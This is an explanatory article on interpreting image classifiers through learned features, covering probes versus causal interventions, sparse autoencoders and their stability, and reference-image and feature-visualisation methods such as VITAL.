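# Explaining neural network decisions by their learned features, for the whole model and for single samples

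## What does it mean to explain a decision by learned features?

An image classifier predicts what a photograph shows. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with adjustable settings called weights. Training on labelled examples adjusts the weights until the answers are mostly right, so no programmer has to describe what a dog looks like. During training, parts of the network come to respond to recognisable things such as fur, wheels or printed lettering. Researchers call these patterns learned features, or often "concepts".

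Explaining a decision by learned features means accounting for the network's answer in terms of these internal detectors. For example, the score for "dog" was high largely because the fur detector responded strongly. The purpose is often practical, since such an explanation might reveal a shortcut that a good accuracy figure would not. One classifier, reported in 2017, recognized horse pictures by a copyright tag that happened to appear on them.

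### One image through two networks

A network might be given a photograph of a dog, scaled to 224 × 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network receives 224 × 224 × 3 numbers, about 150,000 in all. The Stanford CS231n course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks* follow such an input through VGG-16, an Oxford network that researchers still use to try out explanation methods.

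VGG-16 is a convolutional network, so most of its layers consist of filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, here 3 × 3 positions wide and as deep as the incoming block. The layer slides the filter across the block. At every position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. The resulting map, called a channel, shows how strongly the filter's pattern is present at each position. Each number in the channel is an activation.

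The first layer has 64 filters, so it turns the dog image into a block of 224 × 224 × 64 numbers. Every few layers, a pooling step keeps only the largest number in each 2 × 2 square, which halves the width and height, while the number of channels grows. The thirteenth and last convolutional layer outputs a block of 14 × 14 × 512. This block goes through one more pooling step and then three fully connected layers, in which every unit takes in every number from the layer before. These layers produce 4,096 numbers, then another 4,096, then 1,000 raw scores called logits, one for each class in the training set. A fixed formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

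Filters in the first layer respond to edges and blotches of colour. Each input to a later filter already covers several positions in the previous layer, so later filters cover more of the photograph and can respond to whole textures and objects. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, identify channel 274 of VGG-16's last convolutional layer as a detector of fur. For the dog photograph, that channel is a grid of 196 activations, which should be large over the coat and close to zero over the lawn if the label is right. An explanation by learned features is a claim about some of the 4,224 channels in the network's thirteen convolutional layers.

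The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts the same dog photograph into square patches of 16 × 16 pixels, which gives a grid of 14 × 14, again 196. To turn a patch into a patch token, the network flattens it into a list of 768 numbers, multiplies the list by a learned matrix and adds a vector that marks the patch's position. The network also places one extra vector, the class token, in front of the patch tokens. The class token starts out the same for every image. In the Base size of the model, each token has 768 numbers, and twelve layers update all 197 tokens. Each layer has a self-attention step, in which every token takes in weighted portions of every other token, followed by a small network that transforms each token separately.

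The classifier uses only the final class token, so the patches can affect the decision only through that token. In the fine-tuned version, the logit for class *c* is *w_c · y + b_c*, where *y* is the final class token and *w_c* is a list of 768 learned weights.

In a transformer, whose tokens are not already split into filter maps, a feature is usually a direction in a token's 768-dimensional space, and its activation measures how far the token extends along that direction. These directions are commonly found by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each token as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

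### Where and what

For about a decade, the standard way to explain a network's decision about a single image has been a heatmap, which colours each pixel or region by how much it counted towards the output. A heatmap shows where in the image the evidence for the decision is, but not what that evidence is.

Achtibat and colleagues open with three portraits that a network assigns to the age groups 3–7, 25–32, and 60 and over. All three heatmaps highlight the area around the eyes. Using the network's features, they attribute the first prediction to large irises and round eyes, the second to more visible white of the eye and more apparent eyebrows, and the third to heavy wrinkles around the eyes, pronounced tear sacs and a large knobby nose. The heatmaps could not show these differences because irises, brows and wrinkles occupy much the same pixels.

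Heatmaps of bird images have the same problem. For an image that a network classifies as a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the heatmap highlights the head, particularly the black eye and a red stripe. The viewer has to guess whether the colour or the shape of the stripe mattered. Worse, this network's heatmaps highlight the head or upper body for almost any species of bird, so they hardly distinguish one decision from another.

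Many features draw on the same pixel, and a heatmap shows only their total contribution. A credit of 0.6 at the corner of an eye might be 0.5 from wrinkles and 0.1 from eyebrows, or the reverse, and the colour would be the same. Achtibat and colleagues' method, concept relevance propagation, computes a separate map for each feature. A person still has to decide what each feature stands for, and the researchers acknowledge that names such as "red spot" and "black eyes" are their own subjective reading of example images.

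A catalogue of everything the network can detect may show that the network has detectors for irises, wrinkles and eyebrows, but not which of them mattered for its decision about a particular face.

### Two questions, with the class in between

Some notation helps here. Write *a_k(x)* for the activation of feature *k* on input *x*, and *s_c(x)* for the logit of class *c*.

For one input *x* and one output *c*, the per-sample question is how much of *s_c(x)* each feature accounts for. Call that amount the contribution *r_k(x, c)* of feature *k*. In the simplest case, each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and the contributions are exact. In *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026) get this case by training a linear classifier directly on a set of features. A feature's contribution is then its activation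 times its weight for the predicted class. If fur has activation 3 and weight 2 for "dog", it adds 6 to the dog logit. Further back in a network, nonlinear steps lie between the features and the logit, and there is more than one defensible way to divide the logit among the features.

Explaining the whole model involves two questions about its behavior over many inputs. The first is what the network has learned, meaning which patterns make *a_k(x)* large, regardless of how the network then uses them. The second is what the network relies on, meaning how large *r_k(x, c)* typically is over a dataset. A list of features does not answer the second question, because a network can have a detector that it seldom uses.

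In *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) call explanations of one sample "local", explanations of the entire model "global", and explanations of samples that share a category or concept "semi-local". A doctor with one patient's scan wants a local explanation, while someone who asks how the network recognizes dogs wants a semi-local one. The question about dogs can mean either what the network does on images of dogs or what raises the "dog" score on any image, including those it misclassifies.

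The class level matters because an average over a whole model can hide a feature that matters for only a few classes. Suppose a lettering detector adds 5 to the logit on pictures of safes and nothing on other pictures. Over a thousand equally common classes, its average contribution is 0.005, which looks like noise. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) describes an experiment that found such concentration. Zhou and colleagues switched off single units and found that a few of them dominated the accuracy on particular classes. A class average can also hide differences between samples. Eyes may matter for dogs in general but contribute nothing for a dog photographed from behind.

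The quantity being averaged also matters. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024) starts with activations at single patches and aggregates them by image, class and dataset. This connects single samples to the whole dataset, but the aggregated activations only show how often and how strongly features respond, not whether the output depends on them.

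### Encoded, active, used

"The network sees fur" can mean three different things. The network may encode fur, meaning that the presence of fur can be recovered from the activations. The fur feature may be active, meaning that it responds to this particular image. Or the network may use the feature, meaning that changing it would change the output.

The standard test for encoding is a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the network's activations. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, ran probes on networks before and after training. Some of their images showed a large letter built out of small copies of another letter. Using the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, a probe could identify either letter more than 60% of the time even when the network's weights were random, compared with 4.3% by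 chance. The untrained network had not yet learned any task that could use the letter shapes. After a network was trained to classify one property, probes recovered the others less accurately, but still above chance. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence about how a network decides.

A feature can be active on an input without contributing to the model's decision. In the weighted sum above, if the grass feature has activation 5 and weight 0 for "dog", it is the more active of the two features but contributes nothing. Achtibat and colleagues point out that, in real networks, the inputs that activate a channel most are not always the ones where it is most useful to the model.

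Evidence of use requires an intervention. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on an empty background, which it eventually did without error. They then copied a token's activations from a run on one image into a run on another and watched whether the answer followed. They compared the results with those of probes, and the two came apart in both directions:

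- In the final layers, probes recovered the count from the object patches with over 90% accuracy, yet copying those patches across changed nothing.
- In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the object patches, yet copying one from a two-object image into a one-object image moved the answer from 1 to 2.
- The class token supported accurate probing by the middle layers, but copying it flipped the answer only in the final ones.

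The first result follows partly from the design, since no information can pass from the patches to the class token after the last self-attention step. The second is more surprising, because searching with a probe would have missed tokens that mattered. The experiment used one small network on artificial images and checked 20 image pairs, so it shows that the mismatch can happen but is weak evidence of how often it does.

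*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often models use the features they encode. It tested 945 combinations of signal feature, task and model, using models trained on brain recordings. The feature was both encoded and causally used in 68.6% of the combinations, encoded only in 21.1%, and not encoded in the rest. So in nearly a quarter of the combinations where probes found the feature, it failed the test for causal use. The ratio may well be different for image classifiers.

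Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make it a general rule for the field to distinguish the information a network represents from the information it uses. They add that selectivity, a unit's tendency to respond to one kind of thing, has proved a poor predictor of its importance for the task. They also advise care with interventions, because when researchers switch off part of a language model, later parts sometimes compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. A small change in the output can therefore understate how much the intact network relied on the missing part, and even a large change doesn't show what that part did.

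### Two meanings of "local" and "global"

In Wan and colleagues' survey, and in most writing on explanation, "local" means one sample and "global" means the whole model. In work on vision transformers, "local" means part of an image and "global" means the whole of one image. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, for example, describe patch tokens as holding local information and the class token as holding global information.

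The two vocabularies conflict in Benou and Riklin Raviv's paper. Their "global explanations" list the image-level features that contributed to the prediction for a single test image, which Wan and colleagues would call local. Their "local explanations" break one of those features down into patch-level parts of the same image, such as a car or a crosswalk for the feature "street". The terms "per-sample" and "model-wide" avoid this confusion, and "patch" and "image" can then be used for spatial extent.

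A feature that is active at a patch token in the upper left of the grid may have little to do with what the photograph shows in its upper left corner. Marouani and colleagues recount earlier findings that large vision transformers repurpose some patch tokens to store information about the whole image, and that these tokens lose information about their own surroundings. Huang and Chang's finding that object patches in the middle layers carried a little information about the overall count is consistent with this.

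## What counts as one feature?

Achtibat and colleagues' fur detector is a single channel of VGG-16. Treating each channel as one feature is convenient because the channels already exist and all classes share them. But the last convolutional layer outputs a list of 512 numbers at each position, and there are many ways to break that list into parts. Choosing different parts can change which features explain the same decision.

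### Single channels

Reading a network channel by channel assumes that training aligns features with individual channels. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou et al., 2017) tested this by counting how many distinct visual concepts matched a channel in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which has 256 channels. It then applied a random rotation, which replaces the channels with 256 blends of them. A rotation destroys no information, since reversing it recovers the original activations. Yet fewer concepts matched as the rotation grew, so channels are better units than random directions.

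Many channels are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated patterns. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) describes neurons (single entries in a layer's list of activations) that fire for both cellphones and rulers in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. If such a neuron adds 6 to a logit, the explanation doesn't show whether it responded to a cellphone or a ruler.

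The usual explanation for polysemanticity is the superposition hypothesis. A layer with 512 channels can have at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more patterns are worth detecting. The hypothesis is that networks fit in more features than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, so each channel takes part in many features. The overlap causes interference, because a strong response to one feature also produces a weaker response to features with similar directions. This matters little if most features are absent from most images.

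For example, suppose a layer has two channels and three features. Fur raises only the first channel, wheels raise only the second, and printed lettering raises both, in the proportion 0.6 to 0.8. Each channel therefore responds to two features, and no single channel represents lettering.

It is too early to rule out single units as features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the neurons inside a language model's MLPs, the small networks that transform each token separately, are as sparse a feature basis as the sparse autoencoders described below. Sparse here means that tracing a computation takes few units, and some of those neurons can still be hard to interpret.

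### Directions, clusters and factors

A direction combines channels by multiplying each channel's activation by a fixed weight and adding up the results. A single channel is the special case with one weight of 1 and the rest 0. In the example above, the lettering direction has weights 0.6 and 0.8. Using directions assumes that a weighted sum can measure how strongly a feature is present. The same direction applies to every input, so all classes share it.

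The difficulty is that there are infinitely many directions to choose from. A researcher can train a probe on labelled examples of lettering and use its weights, but this only finds features that somebody thought to label. Other methods look for directions in the activations alone. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, write several of these as one problem. Stack the activations from *n* positions into a matrix *A*, and approximate it as

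*A ≈ Z Dᵀ*

where *D* is a dictionary of directions and each row of *Z* lists how much of each dictionary entry goes into one activation. The methods differ in what they allow:

- K-means clustering, which a 2019 method called ACE used, allows one entry per activation. A patch that shows both fur and a collar has to count as one or the other.
- Principal component analysis requires the directions to be perpendicular, so it can never find more features than dimensions.
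- Non-negative matrix factorisation, the basis of the 2023 method CRAFT, allows no negative numbers in *Z* or *D*. Features can add to one another but never cancel.
- Sparse autoencoders compute *Z* with a small trained network and allow only a few non-zero entries per activation.

CRAFT also built a separate dictionary for each class. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, object that this gives a limited view of how a model shares features between classes. Factorising bus images and lorry images separately might produce a wheel factor for each, without showing whether the two are the same feature. That makes it hard to explain why the network mistook a bus for a lorry. The method doesn't require separate dictionaries, though, because the same equation works on all classes at once.

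Researchers still use factorisation. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) applies a version that permits negative activations to three language model families, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2. The resulting features did better than those of sparse autoencoders at steering, which means changing a model's output in an intended direction.

### Sparse autoencoders

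A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes in a layer's activation vector *h*, rewrites it as a longer list of feature activations *a*, and tries to rebuild *h* from that list:

*a = σ(W_enc (h − b))*

*ĥ = W_dec a + b*

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts an offset *b*, computes one weighted sum per feature, and applies a function *σ* that sets most of the results to zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of *W_dec* is the direction of one feature, and the reconstruction *ĥ* is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation. Training the encoder and decoder needs no labels and doesn't change the network under study.

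In the simplest version, *σ* replaces negative numbers with zero, and training minimises

*L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_k a_k*

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on the feature activations, and *λ* sets its weight. Because the penalty grows with the size of the activations as well as their number, it suppresses weaker features, as *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) notes. TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty. Their encoder keeps the *K* largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero, so the analyst fixes the number of active features directly.

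SAEs have many variants. BatchTopK applies the limit on active features to a whole batch, so a complicated image can use more features than a plain one. Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and train each to reconstruct the activation by itself. Transcoders and local-global SAEs compute links between features.

We can illustrate the steps with the two-channel layer from earlier. Suppose the dictionary is fur (1, 0), wheels (0, 1) and lettering (0.6, 0.8), the offset is zero, and the encoder uses the same weights as the decoder. Suppose also that the layer's activation is (3, 4).

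1. The encoder computes 3 for fur, 4 for wheels, and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 for lettering.
2. TopK with *K* = 1 keeps the 5 and sets the other two to zero.
3. The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which matches the original exactly.

The SAE has replaced two moderately active channels with one strongly active feature. However, 3 of fur plus 4 of wheels also gives (3, 4). The SAE outputs lettering only because that takes one feature instead of two, and this answer would be wrong if the photograph showed a dog next to a car. The method relies on the assumption that the description with the fewest features is usually the right one. This is reasonable if features are rare, since two rare features seldom occur together, but it is not guaranteed.

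Researchers usually train an SAE on images of every class, so a single feature can respond to several classes. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) tested whether those classes form a meaningful group. For each feature in DINOv2, a general-purpose vision transformer, they found the smallest category in the WordNet hierarchy that contained all the classes the feature responded to, then computed what share of that category's classes it covered. Across all 40 layers, only 479 of 491,520 SAE features, about one in a thousand, covered more than 99% of their category, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions and none of the 61,440 original units. At layer 36, some features matched whole groups such as whales, warships and woodwind instruments.

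### Are SAE features more coherent?

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues' C²-score measures how consistently a feature responds to the same kind of content. For each image *I*, a heatmap credits feature *k*'s activation to pixels, with the credits scaled to sum to one. DINOv2 supplies a vector describing the content at each pixel. Averaging these vectors, with the credits as weights, gives a single vector *E_k(I)* for whatever the feature responded to in that image. The feature's consistency is then

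*Σ S_k(I) S_k(J) cos(E_k(I), E_k(J))*

summed over all pairs of different images *I* and *J*. Here *S_k(I)* is the feature's activation on the image, scaled to sum to one over the dataset, so the images that activate the feature most count most. The C²-score is the average consistency of all features minus the consistency of a made-up feature with random heatmaps. Without that subtraction, class-specific features would have an unfair advantage, because images of one class resemble each other anyway.

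The score rose from 0.09 for channels to 0.37 for SAE features. The SAEs were applied to a B-cos network, whose design makes it possible to compute the heatmaps exactly. In an ordinary network the heatmaps would be approximate, so the same gain may not appear there.

Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on an ordinary CLIP model. Their MonoSemanticity score is the average similarity of pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the unit. The best original neuron scored 0.01 in every layer they tested, while the best SAE features scored between 0.57 and 1.00. Even when the SAE had no more features than the layer had neurons, about 90% of its features scored higher than the original neurons. When 71 people judged which of two sets of images was more focused on one thing, their judgments matched the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 56% when the two scores were close and 94%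 when they were far apart.

These numbers probably overstate the improvement. An ordinary neuron is somewhat active on most images, so its score averages over nearly the whole dataset. An SAE feature is inactive on most images, so its score averages over far fewer, whether or not the feature has learned anything. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, found that the average MonoSemanticity score barely distinguished trained SAEs from an untrained one, or even from random activations. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) reports that the score also depends heavily on the model used to measure similarity. Some models place all images close together, which makes every feature look coherent. The C²-score subtracts a random baseline, which should help, but it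 also relies on a single model to measure similarity.

Klotz and colleagues' test matches SAE features to human-labelled attributes of birds, then edits a photograph so that exactly one attribute changes, for instance from a plain breast to a spotted one. The matched features should switch on or off with the attribute. Trained SAEs on CLIP passed this test far more often than untrained ones, which scored close to zero. This is good evidence that training finds real visual attributes, although the test does not compare SAE features with the original neurons.

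*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison between neurons and features from learned dictionaries. In three online experiments with 481 people, participants had to recognise a common pattern in the images that most activated a unit, then find it again in new images. The units came from two ordinary classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. Participants did consistently better with dictionary features than with neurons, especially in deeper layers. Because people did the judging, the result avoids the problems with automatic scores.

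Some networks yield clearer features than others. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues trained SAEs on six vision transformers and asked people to click where a feature would fire in a new image. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median score was 86 for a standard supervised transformer and 71 for DINOv2. But participants asked to describe the features in words were most confident about DINOv2's, so a feature may seem clearer than it is.

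### Different runs, different dictionaries

An SAE starts from random weights, and two runs on the same data can end with different dictionaries. Fel and colleagues measured this by pairing up the entries of two dictionaries as favourably as possible and averaging the cosine similarity of the pairs. Identical dictionaries score 1. They compared several methods on DINOv2, each with 2,000 features:

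| Method | Variance explained | Stability across runs |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Semi-non-negative factorisation | 67.4% | 0.93 |
| Convex non-negative factorisation | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |

A stability of 0.54 is a serious problem for an explanation. In one example, the second most important feature for "rabbit" in one run had no good counterpart in another. An analyst who had started from a different random seed would have explained the same decision differently.

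Fel and colleagues' remedy is the archetypal SAE. Dictionary entries in a standard SAE can point in any direction, but here each must be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to one. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations is impractical, so the method first reduces them to 32,000 cluster centres. These centres miss the most extreme activations, so a relaxed version lets each entry move slightly away from its average. As the table shows, this restores the stability of the older factorisation methods with almost no loss in reconstruction quality.

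Some of that stability comes from starting the dictionary at the cluster centres instead of at random. A stable dictionary could still contain the wrong features, so Fel and colleagues made collages of four known objects, such as gems, and checked whether single features could be used to identify which objects were present. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE was 94% accurate, against 81% for TopK. The collages are much simpler than photographs, but the result suggests that the constraint improves the features as well as making them more stable.

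Another reply is that features that change between runs matter less. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of the language model GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as reappearing if another run contained a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few fell in between. Removing unstable features made GPT-2's predictions only slightly worse, even though the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable features because unstable features rarely fire.

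As a group, the unstable features covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, so they were not pure noise. SAEs seem to describe that part with different features each time, much as two people can describe the same flat surface with different pairs of axes. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs and built new SAEs from the ones that recurred most, which gave more stable dictionaries with nearly the same reconstruction quality. The proportions may differ in image classifiers, but an analyst can use the same procedure to check that a feature recurs before naming it in an explanation.

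### Choosing the size and sparsity

The analyst also decides how many features the dictionary has and how many can be active at once. Neither number comes from the network. In Pach and colleagues' experiments, allowing only one active feature gave the most coherent features overall but explained 31% of the variance in the activations. Allowing 50 raised this to 75%. They settled on 20, which explained 67%.

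Dictionary size affects what counts as a single feature. In a larger dictionary, one feature may split into several narrower ones. A general feature can also fail to activate on inputs covered by a more specialised one, which researchers call absorption. For example, a "dog" feature may not activate on a breed that has its own feature. Features that usually occur together may merge into one dictionary entry.

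Klotz and colleagues tried dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features. Small groups of features matched the human labels better than any single feature did, as expected if splitting is common. For TopK SAEs on bird images, larger dictionaries matched the labels better up to a size of 2,048, but their response to edited images peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. Many of the extra matches were probably correlations with something else in the picture. The researchers recommend moderate sizes. Every SAE still fell well short of a probe trained on the original activations, so a lot of information about the attributes was present but not available as individual features.

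Splitting a feature can change an explanation even when the network stays the same. Suppose "striped belly" contributes 6 to a logit and "long beak" contributes 4. If a larger dictionary splits "striped belly" into "stripes" and "belly", with 3 each, "long beak" becomes the top feature. Rankings of single features therefore mean little unless the dictionary is reported with them, and it is safer to compare groups of related features.

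### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE almost never rebuilds an activation exactly. The usual measure of the error is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared length of the error divided by the activation's squared distance from the mean. In the two-channel example, if the mean is zero and the activation is now (3, 3), the lettering feature again has the largest value, 4.2, and the reconstruction is (2.52, 3.36). The unexplained fraction is 0.36 / 18, or 2%.

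A small reconstruction error can still greatly affect the decision. If a class has weights of 5 and −5 on the two channels, its true logit is 15 − 15 = 0, but the reconstruction gives 12.6 − 16.8 = −4.2. Training penalises errors equally in every direction, but only some directions affect the classifier's output.

*Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect by replacing CLIP's image activations with SAE reconstructions. The damage evidently varies a lot with the data. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, the accuracy of one CLIP model fell from 56.6% to between 30.6% and 39.5%, depending on the version of the procedure. On CIFAR-100, another standard image set, accuracy went from 61.1% to between 58.0% and 62.7%.

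One way to avoid the problem is to make the decision depend on the SAE features. Benou and Riklin Raviv's classifier does this, and the FaCT model passes its reconstructions on to the later layers. The change can have little effect on accuracy. When Olson and colleagues trained new linear classifiers on ImageNet, using SAE features instead of the original activations raised accuracy from 83.2% to 83.8% for DINOv2 but lowered it from 80.1% to 78.3% for a ResNet. However, these methods explain a modified model. To explain the original network's decision, the analyst has to list the reconstruction error as a separate contribution, because otherwise the contributions won't add up to the network's actual logit.

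## How is a feature turned into a picture, and does the picture mislead?

Training a dictionary gives each feature a direction and an activation on every image, but doesn't show what the feature detects, such as fur or lettering. An analyst can interpret a feature by looking at real images that activate it strongly (reference images), by computing a synthetic image that does so (a feature visualisation), or by having software choose a word for it (a text label). Any misinterpretation carries over to every explanation that uses the feature.

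### Reference images

To find reference images, the analyst runs a dataset through the network and sorts the images by the feature's activation. A channel has one activation per position, so the analyst first reduces these to one number per image, using either the average or the maximum. The average favours images in which the pattern covers a large area, such as a close-up of a coat, while the maximum favours images with one very clear instance.

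Whole images often don't show which part of them a feature responds to. If a unit's top images all contain both a cat and a basketball, an example from *Human-Aligned Deep Learning* (Carloni, 2025), the unit could be responding to the cat, the ball or the combination. Cropping narrows this down. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) cuts the training images into patches, enlarges them, and keeps the patches with the highest average activation, at most one per image. Masking instead keeps the layout of the photograph and darkens the positions where the feature is inactive.

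Neither method isolates the pattern exactly. An activation deep in the network depends on a much larger area than its own grid square, so a mask can hide part of what caused it. An enlarged crop is a new input, and the feature may respond to it differently than it did to the same patch in context.

### Looking beyond the top few

Many displays show only the five or ten images with the highest activation. In a dataset of a million images, ten images are the top 0.001%. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which introduced a method for labelling units automatically, also sampled images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% for the most interpretable units of two image classifiers. The labels fitted the top 0.1% well, but the wider samples began to include quite different things only slightly related to the label. This is partly to be expected, because if a dataset has a thousand equally common classes, a perfect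 detector for one class has no genuine examples left after the top 0.1%.

The weaker activations also affect the output. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) found that the highest activations account for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect. It also found that the inputs behind lower activations are often very different, and that nobody can reliably predict them from the top images. The thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) masked one range of activations at a time in the last layer before the classifier. Masking lower ranges changed the predictions about as much as masking the highest range, which would not happen if the network relied only on strong activations.

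For example, a channel might have activation 10 on each of 100 photographs of dogs and activation 2 on each of 5,000 photographs of carpets. The ten images that activate it most all show dogs, yet its activations add up to 1,000 over the dogs and 10,000 over the carpets.

Sampling from everything above a threshold introduces a different bias. Strong activations are rare, so most of the sample tends to lie just above the threshold, and a small change in the threshold can replace many of the images. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose replacing the cutoff with a gradual weighting,

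*q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β a_k(x))*

where *p(x)* is how common image *x* is among natural images and *β* sets how strongly the sample favours high activations. With *β* = 1, an image with activation 3 is about 7.4 times as likely to appear as an equally common image with activation 1. On a finite dataset, however, a large *β* again selects a handful of extreme images.

A simpler remedy is to show samples from several activation ranges side by side and state how many images fall in each. If the middle range of the supposed fur detector is full of carpets and dry grass, "dense, fine texture" describes the feature better than "fur".

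### From noise to a picture

Reference images can only show combinations that occur in the dataset. Feature visualisation avoids this limit by constructing an image from scratch, which might show the cat without the basketball. The idea dates from 2009, and the version that most later work builds on comes from *Feature Visualization* (2017). The usual objective is

*x̂ = argmax_x [a_k(x) − λ R(x)]*

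Here *x* can be any image at all, *R(x)* is a penalty that is large for unnatural images, and *λ* is the weight of the penalty. The search for *x̂* goes as follows:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run the image through the trained network and record the feature's activation.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives the effect that a small increase in each pixel value would have on the objective.
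4. Change every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the objective.
5. Repeat from step 2. Carloni used 2,000 rounds for most pictures.

Training a network involves the same kind of calculation, except that training changes the weights and leaves the images alone.

Without the penalty, the result usually looks like coloured static. Suppose an image has about 150,000 pixel values, and changing any one of them by 0.01 in the right direction raises the activation by only 0.0001. Changing them all raises it by about 15, although each change is too small to notice. The right direction can differ from one pixel to the next, so the changes form a fine, irregular pattern instead of a recognisable shape. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compares the resulting artefacts to those in adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them.

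The usual penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row with values 5, 5, 5, 5 has a total variation of 0, while 0, 10, 0, 10 has 30. *SALVE* (2025), which visualises the features of a sparse autoencoder, combines this penalty with one on large pixel values. It also applies random transformations to the image at every step. A pattern that works only at one exact position loses its effect when the image moves by a pixel, so the search favours patterns that still work after these transformations.

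Another approach, the Fourier method, describes the image as a sum of waves and has the search adjust those instead of the pixels, which makes it easier to suppress fine static. MACO, a 2023 refinement, fixes the strength of each wave at its value in a typical photograph and adjusts only how the waves line up.

All of these remedies affect the picture. Zhou and colleagues point out that a visualisation reflects the penalty as well as the feature, so a smooth surface may come from the total variation term. A single maximising image can also be unlike anything the feature normally responds to. Larger pictures may show more variety. When Carloni enlarged the image 3.5 times and ran five times as many rounds, the picture for "lemon" showed whole lemons and slices, both close up and far away. But the method worked poorly on medical images, and Carloni concluded that simple activation maximisation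 is not enough for them.

### Matching the statistics of real images

VITAL, developed by Görgün and colleagues, searches for an image whose activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images. This goal largely replaces maximum activation. To visualise a class, VITAL uses 50 random training images of that class as references. For a channel inside the network, it uses the 50 image patches that activate the channel most.

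For each channel, the method sorts the activations at all positions from lowest to highest, both for the new image and for every reference image. It averages the reference images' sorted lists, and the loss is the mean squared difference between the new image's list and this average. Suppose a channel has four positions and the average list is (0, 0, 1, 5). An image that repeats the pattern everywhere, which plain maximisation would reward, might have (5, 5, 5, 5), giving a loss of (25 + 25 + 16 + 0) / 4 = 16.5.

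Background is also a problem for channels inside the network. Many of the top patches for a beak detector may contain grass, even if the grass doesn't contribute to the detector's activation. VITAL therefore weights each activation by its relevance, the share of the target's activation that relevance propagation attributes to it.

Görgün and colleagues produced pictures for the ImageNet classes and tested whether two models could identify the class. One was the network under study and the other was CLIP, which had no part in making the pictures. These are the results for ResNet50:

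| Images | Identified by ResNet50 | Identified by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| DeepInversion | 100.0% | 29.9% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% |

Across five networks, including two vision transformers, CLIP identified between 56% and 68% of VITAL's pictures and between 4% and 18% of MACO's. People also found VITAL's pictures easier to interpret in two studies, with 58 and 42 participants. VITAL still has trouble with complicated scenes such as ambulances, and some of its animals have the wrong structure, which is understandable because a sorted list of activations does not record where each one was.

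The CLIP result shows that the pictures are recognisable, but it is weak evidence that they are faithful. VITAL builds a picture of a class from the statistics of real photographs of that class, so some of what makes it recognisable may come from the photographs rather than from anything the network relies on. One of the researchers' experiments supports this concern. When they added 20 images from other classes to the reference set, CLIP's accuracy fell to 47.3% while ResNet50 still identified 99.9% of the pictures, so a network can evidently respond strongly to a picture that isn't clean.

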